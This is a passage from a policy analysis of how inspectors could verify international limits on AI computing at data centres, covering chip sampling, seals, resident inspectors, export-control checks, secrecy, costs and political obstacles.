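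The IAEA's two-hour rule would suit a data centre best. Inspectors there for a routine count could ask to see another hall the same morning, and the operator could not treat every routine visit as a warning of a more intrusive inspection.

Wasil and colleagues see a suggestive precedent for data centres in New START's small number of highly structured inspections, which focused on counting hardware. A quota of 18 visits might be enough for routine counts at a few dozen sites, but visits after alarms would need a separate allowance. The IAEA limits inspector-days rather than visits, which is more flexible because one visit may take an afternoon and another two weeks. An ordinary nuclear reactor can receive up to 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year. For plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the limit rises with the square root of the quantity of material, so four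 times as much material doubles the limit. A similar formula would make sense for accelerators, because the number of random checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site.

Managed access needs more adaptation. The chemical convention lets the host log off its computers because they are incidental in a chemical plant, but inspectors come to a data centre to check the computers themselves. New START's covers are a better guide, since they let an inspector count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design. A data centre's operator could show inspectors the chips, serial numbers and cable connections but hide the screens, code and customers' data, which auditors would examine through hashes and sealed replay.

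A host that restricts access under the Chemical Weapons Convention must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is not part of a violation. Without this duty, limits on access could defeat the inspection. If inspectors may choose only five of a building's 20 rooms, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering the one room that holds the evidence.

### Nine tasks

A full inspection of the example site might include nine tasks once the right authority has ordered the visit and the team has arrived. The hours are assumptions because nobody has published a trial of such an inspection.

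| Task | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope | A refusal to open part of the site | Anything outside the agreed area | 30 |
| Secure the records | Missing records, or changes since the operator committed to them | Work that nobody recorded | 20 |
| Count the servers and check 300 accelerators | Undeclared, missing or exchanged chips, if about 1 per cent are irregular | What the chips computed | 340 |
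| Trace network and power cables | A link that bypasses a tap; power for undeclared machines | Forbidden data in permitted traffic; cables already removed | 80 |
| Look for undeclared rooms | Hidden machines at the site | Machines anywhere else | 40 |
| Check seals, cameras and monitors | Tampering, or a gap in the recordings | What somebody did after breaking a seal | 40 |
| Remove sample parts | Altered chips or built-in software | Alterations to only a few chips | 10, plus laboratory work |
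| Compare running jobs with the log | A forbidden or mislabelled job in progress | Work that ended before the visit | 40 |
| Interview staff | Orders to hide something; places to look | What staff don't know or are afraid to tell | 50 |

Writing the report would take another 50 inspector-hours, bringing the total to 700. At six useful hours a day, ten inspectors would take about 12 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention normally limits a challenge inspection to 84 hours, and finishing in that time would require about 34 inspectors. The visit would use about 88 eight-hour inspector-days, more than the IAEA's yearly allowance for a reactor. A visit after an alarm could be much shorter, because the inspectors would go straight to the suspicious machines.

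### Scope and records

The inspectors and the operator first agree on the boundary of the site and the question the inspection should answer. In the earlier example, the alarm concerned 1,000 accelerators with 40 per cent of their time unexplained, so the question is what they did in that time. The boundary has to include every machine the accelerators could exchange data with. If it includes only the racks named in the alarm, the inspectors may miss the storage where the results went.

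The inspectors secure the records next, because records are easier to alter than hardware. Within the limits that protect secrets, they copy the job schedule, the maintenance history and the list of people who entered the halls, then check the copies against the hashes the operator handed over earlier. Maintenance records are useful because staff write them for their own purposes. If technicians replaced 40 network cables in a hall on the day the alarm began, someone should be able to explain why.

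### Counting the accelerators

The example site's 100,000 accelerators would fill 12,500 servers if each server held eight. Inspectors can count the servers as they walk through the halls, which takes about 35 hours of labour at ten seconds per server. They then check a random sample of accelerators more closely. For each one, they have the chip sign a random number with its built-in secret key, then shut the server down, open it and read the serial number on the part. The signature and the serial number must both match the operator's declaration.

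The signature is harder to fake than a label, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

If 1 per cent of the accelerators are irregular, a sample of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one irregular accelerator. The table is based on two inspectors spending half an hour on each accelerator in the sample, for a total of 300 inspector-hours. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips per year, or roughly one every two hours, which would double the total.

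The inspectors should check one accelerator in each of 300 different servers. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight accelerators in each would be quicker and would cover 304 accelerators, but an operator that installs undeclared hardware usually installs whole servers. Checking all eight accelerators in a server would therefore reveal little more than checking one, and the chance of finding an irregular server would fall from 95 to about 32 per cent.

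The inspectors should also sample positions in the halls rather than entries in the operator's inventory, because a sample drawn from the inventory could never include an undeclared chip. A sample drawn from the halls can't include a declared chip that has been moved elsewhere, but the full count makes up for this. If the total number of chips equals the declared number, every missing chip must have been replaced by an undeclared one, which the sample from the halls can find.

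A clean result does not rule out small violations. If only ten accelerators were irregular, 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding one.

### Cables, rooms and seals

Inspectors need to find every link that leaves the monitored groups of accelerators and confirm that it passes through a tap, but they don't have to follow every network cable. They also check a random selection of racks for cables that don't appear on the plans.

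Inspectors can find undeclared machines by tracing the power cables. They start at the grid connection and measure the power on each branch separately. A thousand hidden accelerators drawing 600 watts each would use 0.6 megawatts, which is 1 per cent of what the declared accelerators use when busy. That load would be hard to notice on the main meter but obvious on a cable that is supposed to supply only offices and lights.

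The hidden machines would also need cooling, so inspectors can follow the pipes and look for warm walls with a thermal camera. They can also compare the building's outside dimensions with the rooms on the floor plan. If these don't match, the missing space may be a sealed lift shaft, which the operator can open to show inspectors what is inside.

The inspectors then examine the seals, cameras and monitoring devices left by earlier teams. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such equipment should meet the IAEA's standard, which requires that any tampering be detectable. This is easier to achieve than making the equipment tamper-proof. The IAEA's traditional metal seal has unique markings on the inside, which staff photograph before use and compare with the photographs when the seal returns to the laboratory.

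If an AI agreement did not penalise a broken seal in itself, the operator would have a reason to break it. In 2006, European Commission officials sealed a room at the German energy company E.ON during a competition inspection and returned the next day to find signs that someone had opened it. E.ON suggested innocent causes, including a cleaning product. The Commission couldn't show that anyone had removed a document, but it fined E.ON €38 million for the broken seal alone, and the EU courts upheld the fine.

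### Parts, jobs and people

A serial number doesn't show whether someone has altered an accelerator, so the inspectors take a few away for laboratory study. Specialists can X-ray an accelerator, read its built-in software and compare it with one of known origin. If 10 per cent of the accelerators had the same alteration, a sample of five would have a 41 per cent chance of including one, and a 95 per cent chance would require a sample of 29. Destructive tests on 29 accelerators would destroy $870,000 of hardware, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

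The two sides must also agree on where the laboratory will be. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample taken in the United States leave the country for analysis. If a similar condition applied to chips, each country would need a laboratory that the other side could trust.

To compare running jobs with the log, inspectors choose a moment without warning and record which job each sampled accelerator is supposed to be running. They check this against the power and network readings from that moment, and auditors later replay some of the work. A mismatch is strong evidence because the operator had no time to prepare an explanation. But the comparison covers only the hours of the visit, and an operator with a day's notice would probably have stopped any forbidden job.

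Interviews can reveal events from further in the past. Wasil and colleagues propose semi-structured interviews with key staff, in which everyone gets the same basic questions and the interviewer can follow up on the answers. They also suggest regular in-person conversations, because a determined employer may stop staff from contacting the verifier on their own. Even a technician with nothing else to report may remember an unusual delivery or a hall that closed for a week. But most technicians won't know what a job was for, and some will be afraid to talk.

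That fear can make a formal right to interviews almost useless. The United Nations gave its weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to speak to people in private. In January 2003, their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the inspectors had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad, and that each would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at a government office. An AI agreement could make private interviews routine and choose the staff at random, so that being interviewed would not make anyone look like an informer.

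### Visits, cameras and resident inspectors

An inspection shows the state of a site on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras, which would keep the findings up to date, mainly by showing whether the declared chips stay in the building. This is cheaper than recounting the chips each month. Cameras are useful for monitoring things that should not change, such as a locked rack or a switched-off hall. They are less useful in a busy hall where technicians open servers all day and the verifier can't tell a repair from a forbidden change.

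Cameras also depend on the host's continued consent. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, including some at workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges. The IAEA later concluded that it could not reconstruct what had happened while the cameras were gone. Accelerators, like centrifuge parts, are valuable and easy to move. After a long gap in the recordings, inspectors would have to count them again and might never trace any missing ones.

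Resident inspectors can respond to what they see. American inspectors spent thirteen years beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk because it assembled a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. They measured vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile, could have up to eight missile canisters a year opened for inspection, and installed an X-ray scanner for outgoing missiles. In March 1990, during a dispute over the scanner, the Soviet side sent missiles out without a scan. The inspectors had no power to stop them, but the American government knew at once and could protest promptly.

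At both factories, the forbidden product was huge and had to leave by road or rail, which is not the case at a data centre. Inspectors at a data centre's loading dock could track whole racks in much the same way, though a single accelerator would fit in a bag. They would not detect a trained model leaving through a fibre-optic cable, which would have to be monitored with taps.

Keeping two inspectors on site around the clock, all year, takes 17,520 hours of work, or about ten full-time staff. The same labour would be enough for 25 full visits to the example site. If those visits started on random dates, there would be only an even chance that at least one began during a given ten-day violation, whereas resident inspectors would be present throughout.

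Resident inspectors are therefore the better choice at sites large enough to matter where a violation could be over in days. They could also start work within minutes of an alarm. Visits are enough where the violation leaves lasting traces, such as undeclared racks. For hundreds of smaller sites, a verifier may only be able to afford cameras and seals with occasional visits. Some treaties have combined methods. Wasil and colleagues note that START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty, paired inspections with continuous monitoring of certain facilities.

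### Physical checks on exported chips

The closest existing practice is the enforcement of US export controls, which involves checking where a product is and who uses it, but not what a chip has computed. It therefore covers only some of the nine tasks.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, sends officers abroad to check whether exported goods are where they should be. Each check can end in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the customer is complying. "Unfavorable" means something is wrong, such as the goods having been diverted to another user. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the customer would not cooperate or let the officer in. Either of the last two ratings should put the customer on a watch list.

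Officers can make few such visits. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. There were 9.35 million exports in that time, or about 14,600 for each check. This ratio understates coverage, because the total includes many harmless goods and the bureau picks shipments that seem risky. Because of that selection, the results can't be used to estimate how many shipments are diverted. The audit doesn't report separately on AI chips.

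The bureau also failed to follow up many of the checks, and the auditors found 99 still open in its records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. For most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but nobody had submitted the result for approval, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases the result was unsatisfactory, yet the bureau had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list. Its managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because their software could not warn them of overdue checks. An AI verifier with hundreds of alarms a day would need software that can at least give such warnings.

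The threat of trade restrictions seems to have helped the bureau gain access. In October 2022, it announced that a customer could go on a list that restricts its purchases if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, and on a stricter list after another 60 days. The number of checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year. China also ended its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which may explain part of the increase.

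The most advanced AI chips can't legally go to China, so the important checks on them take place in other countries, and chip makers carry out some of these. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had tried to inspect equipment at Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Southeast Asia. Some of the computers were still in their boxes, and Nvidia met resistance when it asked to examine certain units. According to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel responded by putting Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025. Huang could not immediately confirm whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department.

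The refusal therefore had a consequence, but perhaps a small one. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found large imports after the cut-off. Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for others, so a customer that Nvidia refuses to supply may still get its chips through other companies. Megaspeed disputes that it was uncooperative. It says that it cooperated with US inspections, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips. Both accounts could be true, since a company can admit government officials and still obstruct a supplier.

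No public count of Nvidia's inspections appears to exist, so outsiders cannot work out how often the company finds a problem. The evidence that the checks as a whole miss problems is better. Huang told the senators that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, further down the supply chain than Nvidia's own customers. A week earlier, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) had described a case in which Bloomberg traced one server rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte. In another case, US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that people who diverted AI servers to China had deceived inspectors.

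The US government has since begun doing more of its checking before chips are shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file certain reports. It also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The government can withhold a licence from a buyer that refuses inspectors, whereas Nvidia had nothing to withhold once its chips were in other hands.

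Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system meant to verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its direct customers. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang acknowledged not every customer or country would accept it. Where they don't, inspectors will still have to visit the data centre and read the chips' serial numbers.

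## Practical obstacles to inspecting AI facilities

Inspectors from a rival state would ask to see much more than Nvidia did at Megaspeed, and the operator would have better reasons to refuse.

### Secrecy

An inspector with access to the right port could copy a terabyte of model weights onto a disk the size of a matchbox in about 17 minutes, at a gigabyte a second. Leaking the same weights through a slow hidden signal would take centuries. The operator can prevent such copying by searching inspectors, banning their devices and keeping them away from the ports.

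It is much harder to stop an inspector from leaving with an idea. An engineer can describe a better training method in a paragraph, and an inspector who understood it could remember it without notes. Even the layout of a hall reveals information, because the number of accelerators that share fast links suggests how the company divides its models.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, binds the staff of its verification body to confidentiality and makes leaks a crime. This should deter an inspector who wants to sell a secret, but is less likely to deter one whose government asked for the secret and would shelter them afterwards. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that an idea had leaked, since a rival laboratory could say it had come up with the idea independently.

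The alternative is to show people less. Nuclear inspections relied on people looking at sensitive things, whereas an article on the website Lawfare recommends "privacy-preserving" computation, in which the operator runs agreed code on its private data and the verifier sees only a result that it can check. The sealed audits described earlier use the same principle. It works for records, but it can't count chips or trace a cable, so people still have to enter the halls.

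Results can also give away secrets. Daley warns that a series of summary reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state must also consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from data the rival stores today.

If the company at the example site had permission to train and reported its training chip-hours every day, a rival could see when each large run started and stopped. A quarterly total would hide this, but 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so the report would come too late. A sealed computer could instead check the figures daily and report only whether the company had stayed under its cap.

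Daley calls the general requirement "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley considers it conjecture that such leakage could be reduced in a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state.

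Companies that fear losing trade secrets can lobby against inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies did so for this reason in the 1990s, when inspections were proposed under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention still has no standing inspectorate. Daley points out that the talks also involved disputes over biodefence and export controls, so the lobbying was only part of the reason.

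### Spying and sabotage

An inspection allows outsiders to do much of what a saboteur would want to do. In the full inspection described earlier, the team opens 300 servers and takes parts away. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) explains that a tenant or technician with regular physical access could get past door cards, cameras and access logs, plant a listening device near a server, or replace a component with one that secretly sends out data.

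Their article, which is about neighbours and contractors, suggests that inspectors would add less risk than an operator might claim. Short-term contractors already swap servers in many data centres. An escorted inspector who touches nothing is probably less dangerous than a contractor working alone at night. The inspector could choose the server and watch while the operator's technicians did all the handling.

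The inspectors' equipment needs a different safeguard. Suppose the inspectors bring ten identical current probes, and the operator picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If one probe contains a hidden transmitter, the operator has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. But if all ten share a flaw that looks like an innocent design choice, taking the nine apart may reveal nothing.

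Equipment with complex chips is the hardest to clear. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that rivals can agree to physical inspection but will probably never trust the same chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside AI chips. Cankaya therefore uses parts simple enough to examine under a microscope wherever both sides have to trust the same device.

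Building design can also limit the damage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that protect models from the most capable state attackers by isolating systems from one another and using one-way data links. According to RAND, such sites can be built today with proven technology. An inspector in the cooling plant of one should have no route to the weights. However, the design is for purpose-built inference sites, and converting an existing training cluster could be much harder. Scher and Thiergart expect the theft of weights and methods to be much harder to prevent than the theft of chips, even with international help.

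It also matters who sends the inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country with frontier laboratories might be lenient with its own companies or use inspections to spy on others. It recommends that Australia, which has no such laboratories, contribute to an international inspectorate, though it concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. MIRI's draft instead gives both the United States and China all the information that the treaty body collects. A neutral inspectorate would have less reason to spy, but its files would be a target for spies from any country. The best protection is to hold little more than hashes and pass-or-fail results.

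Some states may also fear that inspections would help an attacker. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the location of frontier AI infrastructure as a strategic choice as well as a commercial one, and MIRI's draft would permit attacks on AI facilities as a last resort. A state might therefore worry that an inspector's floor plan or record of the power cables would be used to choose targets. Satellites can already photograph substations and cooling plants, though, so inspections would add risk mainly by revealing what is indoors.

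### Tenants and military users

Many data centres belong to one company but house machines owned by others. Shah and Feldman report that this arrangement, called colocation, accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. If a rule covered only the largest clusters, inspectors might therefore encounter colocation less often than the number of buildings suggests.

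A landlord can admit inspectors to the building but may have no right to open a tenant's racks or records. National law could require every lease to permit inspections. Without that permission, one tenant's refusal could leave a large gap in the inspection. A tenant with 5 per cent of the example site's accelerators would have 5,000 chips. If these were H100s running at full theoretical speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

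Cloud customers share machines as well as buildings, so an inspector who looked at one server's memory might see both a hospital's records and a bank's code. Sealed replay protects these customers if they trust the sealed equipment, but most of them will have had no part in choosing it.

Facilities that do military work are harder to inspect. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Even a monitor that reads no files might reveal which sites support national security and how quickly a state could mobilise its computing.

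*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two traditions of nuclear inspection, neither of which is an exact model for inspecting AI facilities. The IAEA checks that states' civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian, while arms control treaties let states check each other's weapons. An AI agreement between rivals might require inspections based on mutual suspicion, as in arms control, but in commercial buildings more like the sites the IAEA inspects.

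The agreement could exempt a limited number of military accelerators. Inspectors would count the chips entering an exempt building and measure its power supply, but would not learn what the chips compute. The limit would have to be low, because 1,000 exempt H100s running at full theoretical speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 117 days, or three such runs a year. If a state insisted on exempting 100,000, inspecting its other sites would establish very little.

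### Evidence that disappears before the inspectors arrive

An operator can stop a job in seconds but needs much longer to remove a hall full of servers. The table shows what might be left at the example site after three notice periods. It assumes that ten technicians work around the clock in pairs and each pair removes one server every half hour.

| Evidence | Time needed to remove it | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 5 days |
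|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running job and data in chip memory | Seconds | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Operator's own files and logs | Seconds to hours | Probably gone | Gone | Gone |
| One cable that bypasses a tap | Minutes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 125 undeclared servers with 1,000 accelerators | 12.5 hours | Mostly there | Gone | Gone |
| All 12,500 declared servers | 52 days | There | There | About 90% there |
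| Extra power and cooling equipment | Weeks | There | There | Mostly there |
| Hashes and readings the verifier already has | Cannot be removed | There | There | There |

An operator can quickly make the files on an encrypted disk unreadable, however large they are, by destroying the key. Shortening the notice of an inspection from 24 hours to two would therefore save little digital evidence, but it would help considerably in finding undeclared servers. Cameras and a watch on the exits help even with longer notice, because a hundred technicians could empty the whole site in just over five days but could hardly hide the trucks they used.

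For digital evidence, the remedy is for the verifier to hold commitments before anyone gives notice of an inspection. Commitments from network taps do not cover work that produced no outside traffic, or anything that happened before the taps were installed.

The operator might also try to save the forbidden model. If the network limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours. With 24 hours' notice of an inspection, the operator would not quite have time to send a complete copy over the network, but five days would be plenty. At 100 gigabits a second, a common speed for data-centre links, the copy would take 80 seconds.

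An inspection can slow a cheating operator even if it finds nothing. An operator who pauses a forbidden run before a 12-day visit loses 12 days, plus any work since the last saved copy. Several visits a year could therefore noticeably delay a long run.

### The cost of downtime

The market price of computing gives a rough measure of what an interruption costs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly updated indexes of rental prices for H100, A100 and B200 GPUs. The indexes combine prices from large cloud companies, smaller providers and marketplaces with surveys of longer contracts.

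Closing the example site for a day would take 2.4 million chip-hours out of use. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the operator would lose $4.8 million, and at $4 it would lose $9.6 million. It could lose more, because it might owe its customers compensation and would be unlikely to find 100,000 replacement chips to rent for a single day at the usual price.

However, very little inspection work requires closing the whole site. If inspectors open 300 eight-chip servers and each is off for an hour, the operator loses 2,400 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $4,800, a thousandth of the cost of closing the site for a day.

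Pausing suspicious jobs costs more. The three-day pause of 1,000 accelerators in the earlier example would cost $144,000. An honest operator who faced 110 needless inspections a year, each with a pause like this, would lose about $16 million, or roughly 0.9 per cent of the site's yearly rental value of $1.75 billion. A fund could repay the operator whenever inspectors found nothing wrong.

Memory wipes are the main exception. In Amodo's early test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours. If every rack at the example site needed that long once a month, the operator would lose about 3.3 per cent of its capacity, or $58 million a year. An operator could afford monthly wipes, but wiping every few minutes, as one proposal for an inference-only rule would require, is impossible without much faster methods.

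### Sites, staff and pay

No official count of the world's large AI data centres or their accelerators appears to exist. National totals of data centres are a poor substitute. The Lowy Institute counts 160 data centres in Australia and 90 more in development, although the country has no frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would leave out most of these buildings.

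The verifier can roughly estimate how many inspectors it needs from the number of accelerators. Ten million accelerators would fill 100 sites the size of the example site, and a full inspection of one site takes about 88 inspector-days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year on site, 88 inspectors could fully inspect every site once a year. For 30 million accelerators, the verifier would need about 264.

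Existing inspectorates are about this size. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW fields about 100 international officials to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of between two and three per facility. Yearly visits to large AI sites are therefore well within the scale of inspections that governments have organised before.

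Responding to alarms could require many more inspectors than routine visits. If false alarms led to 110 inspections a year at each of 100 honest sites, and each inspection took five inspector-days, the verifier would need 550 inspectors for these visits alone. A second independent audit before each inspection would cut the rate to about one visit per site a year, which five or six inspectors could handle. Improving the audits would therefore save far more labour than speeding up inspections.

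Pay is a more awkward problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control inspectorates usually recruit from fields with few private employers, but an AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

Even the highest salaries would be affordable. A hundred inspectors at $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, about 0.17 per cent of the rental value of the computing at 100 sites. Most of the work doesn't need such highly paid experts. In the full inspection described earlier, the work that does need them (securing records, comparing jobs with the log and interviewing staff) takes 110 of the 700 hours. If one inspector in six were a $3 million expert and the others earned $130,000, the payroll for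 100 inspectors would be about $60 million a year.

Governments might still refuse to pay an inspector 20 times as much as a diplomat. They could make the job more attractive in other ways, for example by not copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Such a limit forces an organisation to replace at least a seventh of the affected staff each year.

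Protecting company secrets makes it harder to recruit inspectors. An engineer who joins the inspectorate for a few years and then returns to a company brings other companies' ideas. A two-year waiting period would make those ideas less valuable, but it would cost the engineer $1 million to $6 million in industry salary. The inspectorate could pay engineers to wait. That would be expensive, though the amount would be small compared with the value of the computing it inspects.

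### The pace of change

Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not changed fundamentally. They estimate that AI capabilities change over cycles of six to 24 months, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its procedures continuously.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips with secure counters for their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years, or roughly three to 16 of those cycles. In that time, advanced chipmaking may spread to more countries, which would leave governments with more than a few manufacturers to regulate.

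Limits on computing also become less effective over time. If training methods became twice as efficient every six months, after two years a run at the legal limit would achieve what previously required 16 times as much computing. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without further training. An inspector might then confirm that a facility fully complied with a limit that no longer restricted what its AI could do.

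Physical inspections should go out of date more slowly, because servers still need power cables and inspectors can still check whether a seal is broken. Some monitors may also work on new hardware, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier remained accurate on a GPU model that was not in its training data. The numerical limits, the lists of permitted programs and the replay software are most likely to go out of date.

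A treaty could fix the inspectors' powers and leave these details to a technical annex that experts revise twice a year. But a state that benefits from an outdated limit would have a reason to delay revising it. The treaty could remove that advantage by lowering the limit automatically on a fixed schedule unless all parties agreed to keep it.

Testing also has to speed up. Daley describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that the 1996 test-ban treaty later used. The group's work shows that joint technical work can come before a political agreement, but AI would need much shorter cycles.

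### Machines with two uses

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors learn little from finding GPUs, because the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. They contrast GPUs with sarin, a nerve agent whose discovery is significant because it has no civilian use. This contrast is a little too sharp, since the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. For those, inspectors compare a plant's equipment and output with what its owner declared.

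Inspectors are about as likely to find a hall full of accelerators at a site that is breaking the rules as at one that is complying, so finding one barely changes the odds of a violation.

Daley discusses work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why this matters for treaties. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the equipment around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. A large AI cluster is as visible as a missile silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses.

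The most useful remedy is to write rules that make forbidden work look different from permitted work. If a site may run only inference and must keep fast links within small groups of accelerators, a fast cable between groups is evidence of a violation. If inspectors would find such a cable at half of all cheating sites but at only one in 1,000 honest sites, finding one would multiply the odds of a violation by 500. The drawback is that honest operators cannot use their machines in other ways.

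The arrangement of a facility's cables cannot show whether someone is asking a permitted model to design a vaccine or a poison. Limits on research are hard to verify for a similar reason, because a small experiment may look like any other job. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check such limits and ranks them by their benefits and drawbacks, such as loss of privacy. Only one of its four groups of methods concerns the use of declared chips. The others deal with covert projects, high-risk organisations and the wider spread of the technology, so inspecting data centres would probably be only a small part of enforcing a limit on research.

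### Which obstacles money can remove

The table ranks the obstacles by how hard they are to remove with money and preparation, easiest first. The order is a judgement based on the estimates above.

| Obstacle | Most useful preparation | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Open a sample of servers; compensate for pauses | Slow memory wipes |
| Number of sites, staff and pay | Better audits before visits; market salaries for a few experts | Inspectors' ties to the industry |
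| Loss of evidence | Fit taps and cameras before any alarm | Work that leaves no outside trace |
| Commercial tenants | Put inspection rights in every lease | Customers' distrust of sealed equipment |
| Pace of change | Regular joint tests; limits that tighten automatically | Disputes over each revision |
| Spying and sabotage | Let the operator handle hardware; use simple instruments | Flaws that neither side finds |
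| Secrecy | Release only pass-or-fail results | Ideas that inspectors pick up on site |
| Dual use | Write rules that separate permitted from forbidden work | The purpose of permitted work |
| Military sites | Limit and count exempt chips | Whatever those chips compute |

Loss of evidence ranks this high only if the verifier prepares early. If a treaty took effect before anyone had installed taps, it would rank near the bottom, because a deleted record with no fingerprint can't be recovered at any budget.

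### Would states still refuse?

Some researchers think the remaining obstacles are manageable. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data centres to become verifiable within years, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues from history that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed successfully. It recommends developing affordable ways to check hardware that protect privacy, and setting up an incomplete system whose legal powers states could extend quickly when they wanted to.

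Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, though these may fail when an attacker tests them. They also argue that a severe shared danger can make rivals cooperate quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis.

The first argument for expecting inspections to be refused is political. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do, but it does not analyze those problems. Panda writes that technology sometimes limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles were domestic and international politics.

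Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying and demands for proof increase each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up the cycle.

A state will accept inspections if the assurance it gains about its rival is worth more than the secrets and working time it loses. Suppose the assurance is worth 10 units, the lost secrets 12 and the lost time 1, so the state refuses. If engineers halve the loss of secrets, the total loss falls to 7 and the state accepts. But if the state expects to win the race and values the assurance at only 2, it still refuses after the same improvement. Daley makes this point about a leader who expects a lasting monopoly on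 the most advanced AI.

The history supports both views. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in two Joint Verification Experiments. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests, signed in 1974, took effect in 1990. The experiments helped settle a real technical dispute, but the Cold War was also ending, and the scientists might have achieved little ten years earlier.

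Relations between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents, but neither gives anyone a right to inspect (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026), by a team that includes American and Chinese researchers, recommended further research and testing with public authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

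Trials at working data centres could start without a treaty. The Lowy Institute proposes that governments support voluntary pilots in which new sites install monitoring equipment and admit researchers. If the pilots also measured how much secret information the equipment and the visitors could extract, governments would have evidence about the risk they fear most.

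## Sites that nobody has declared

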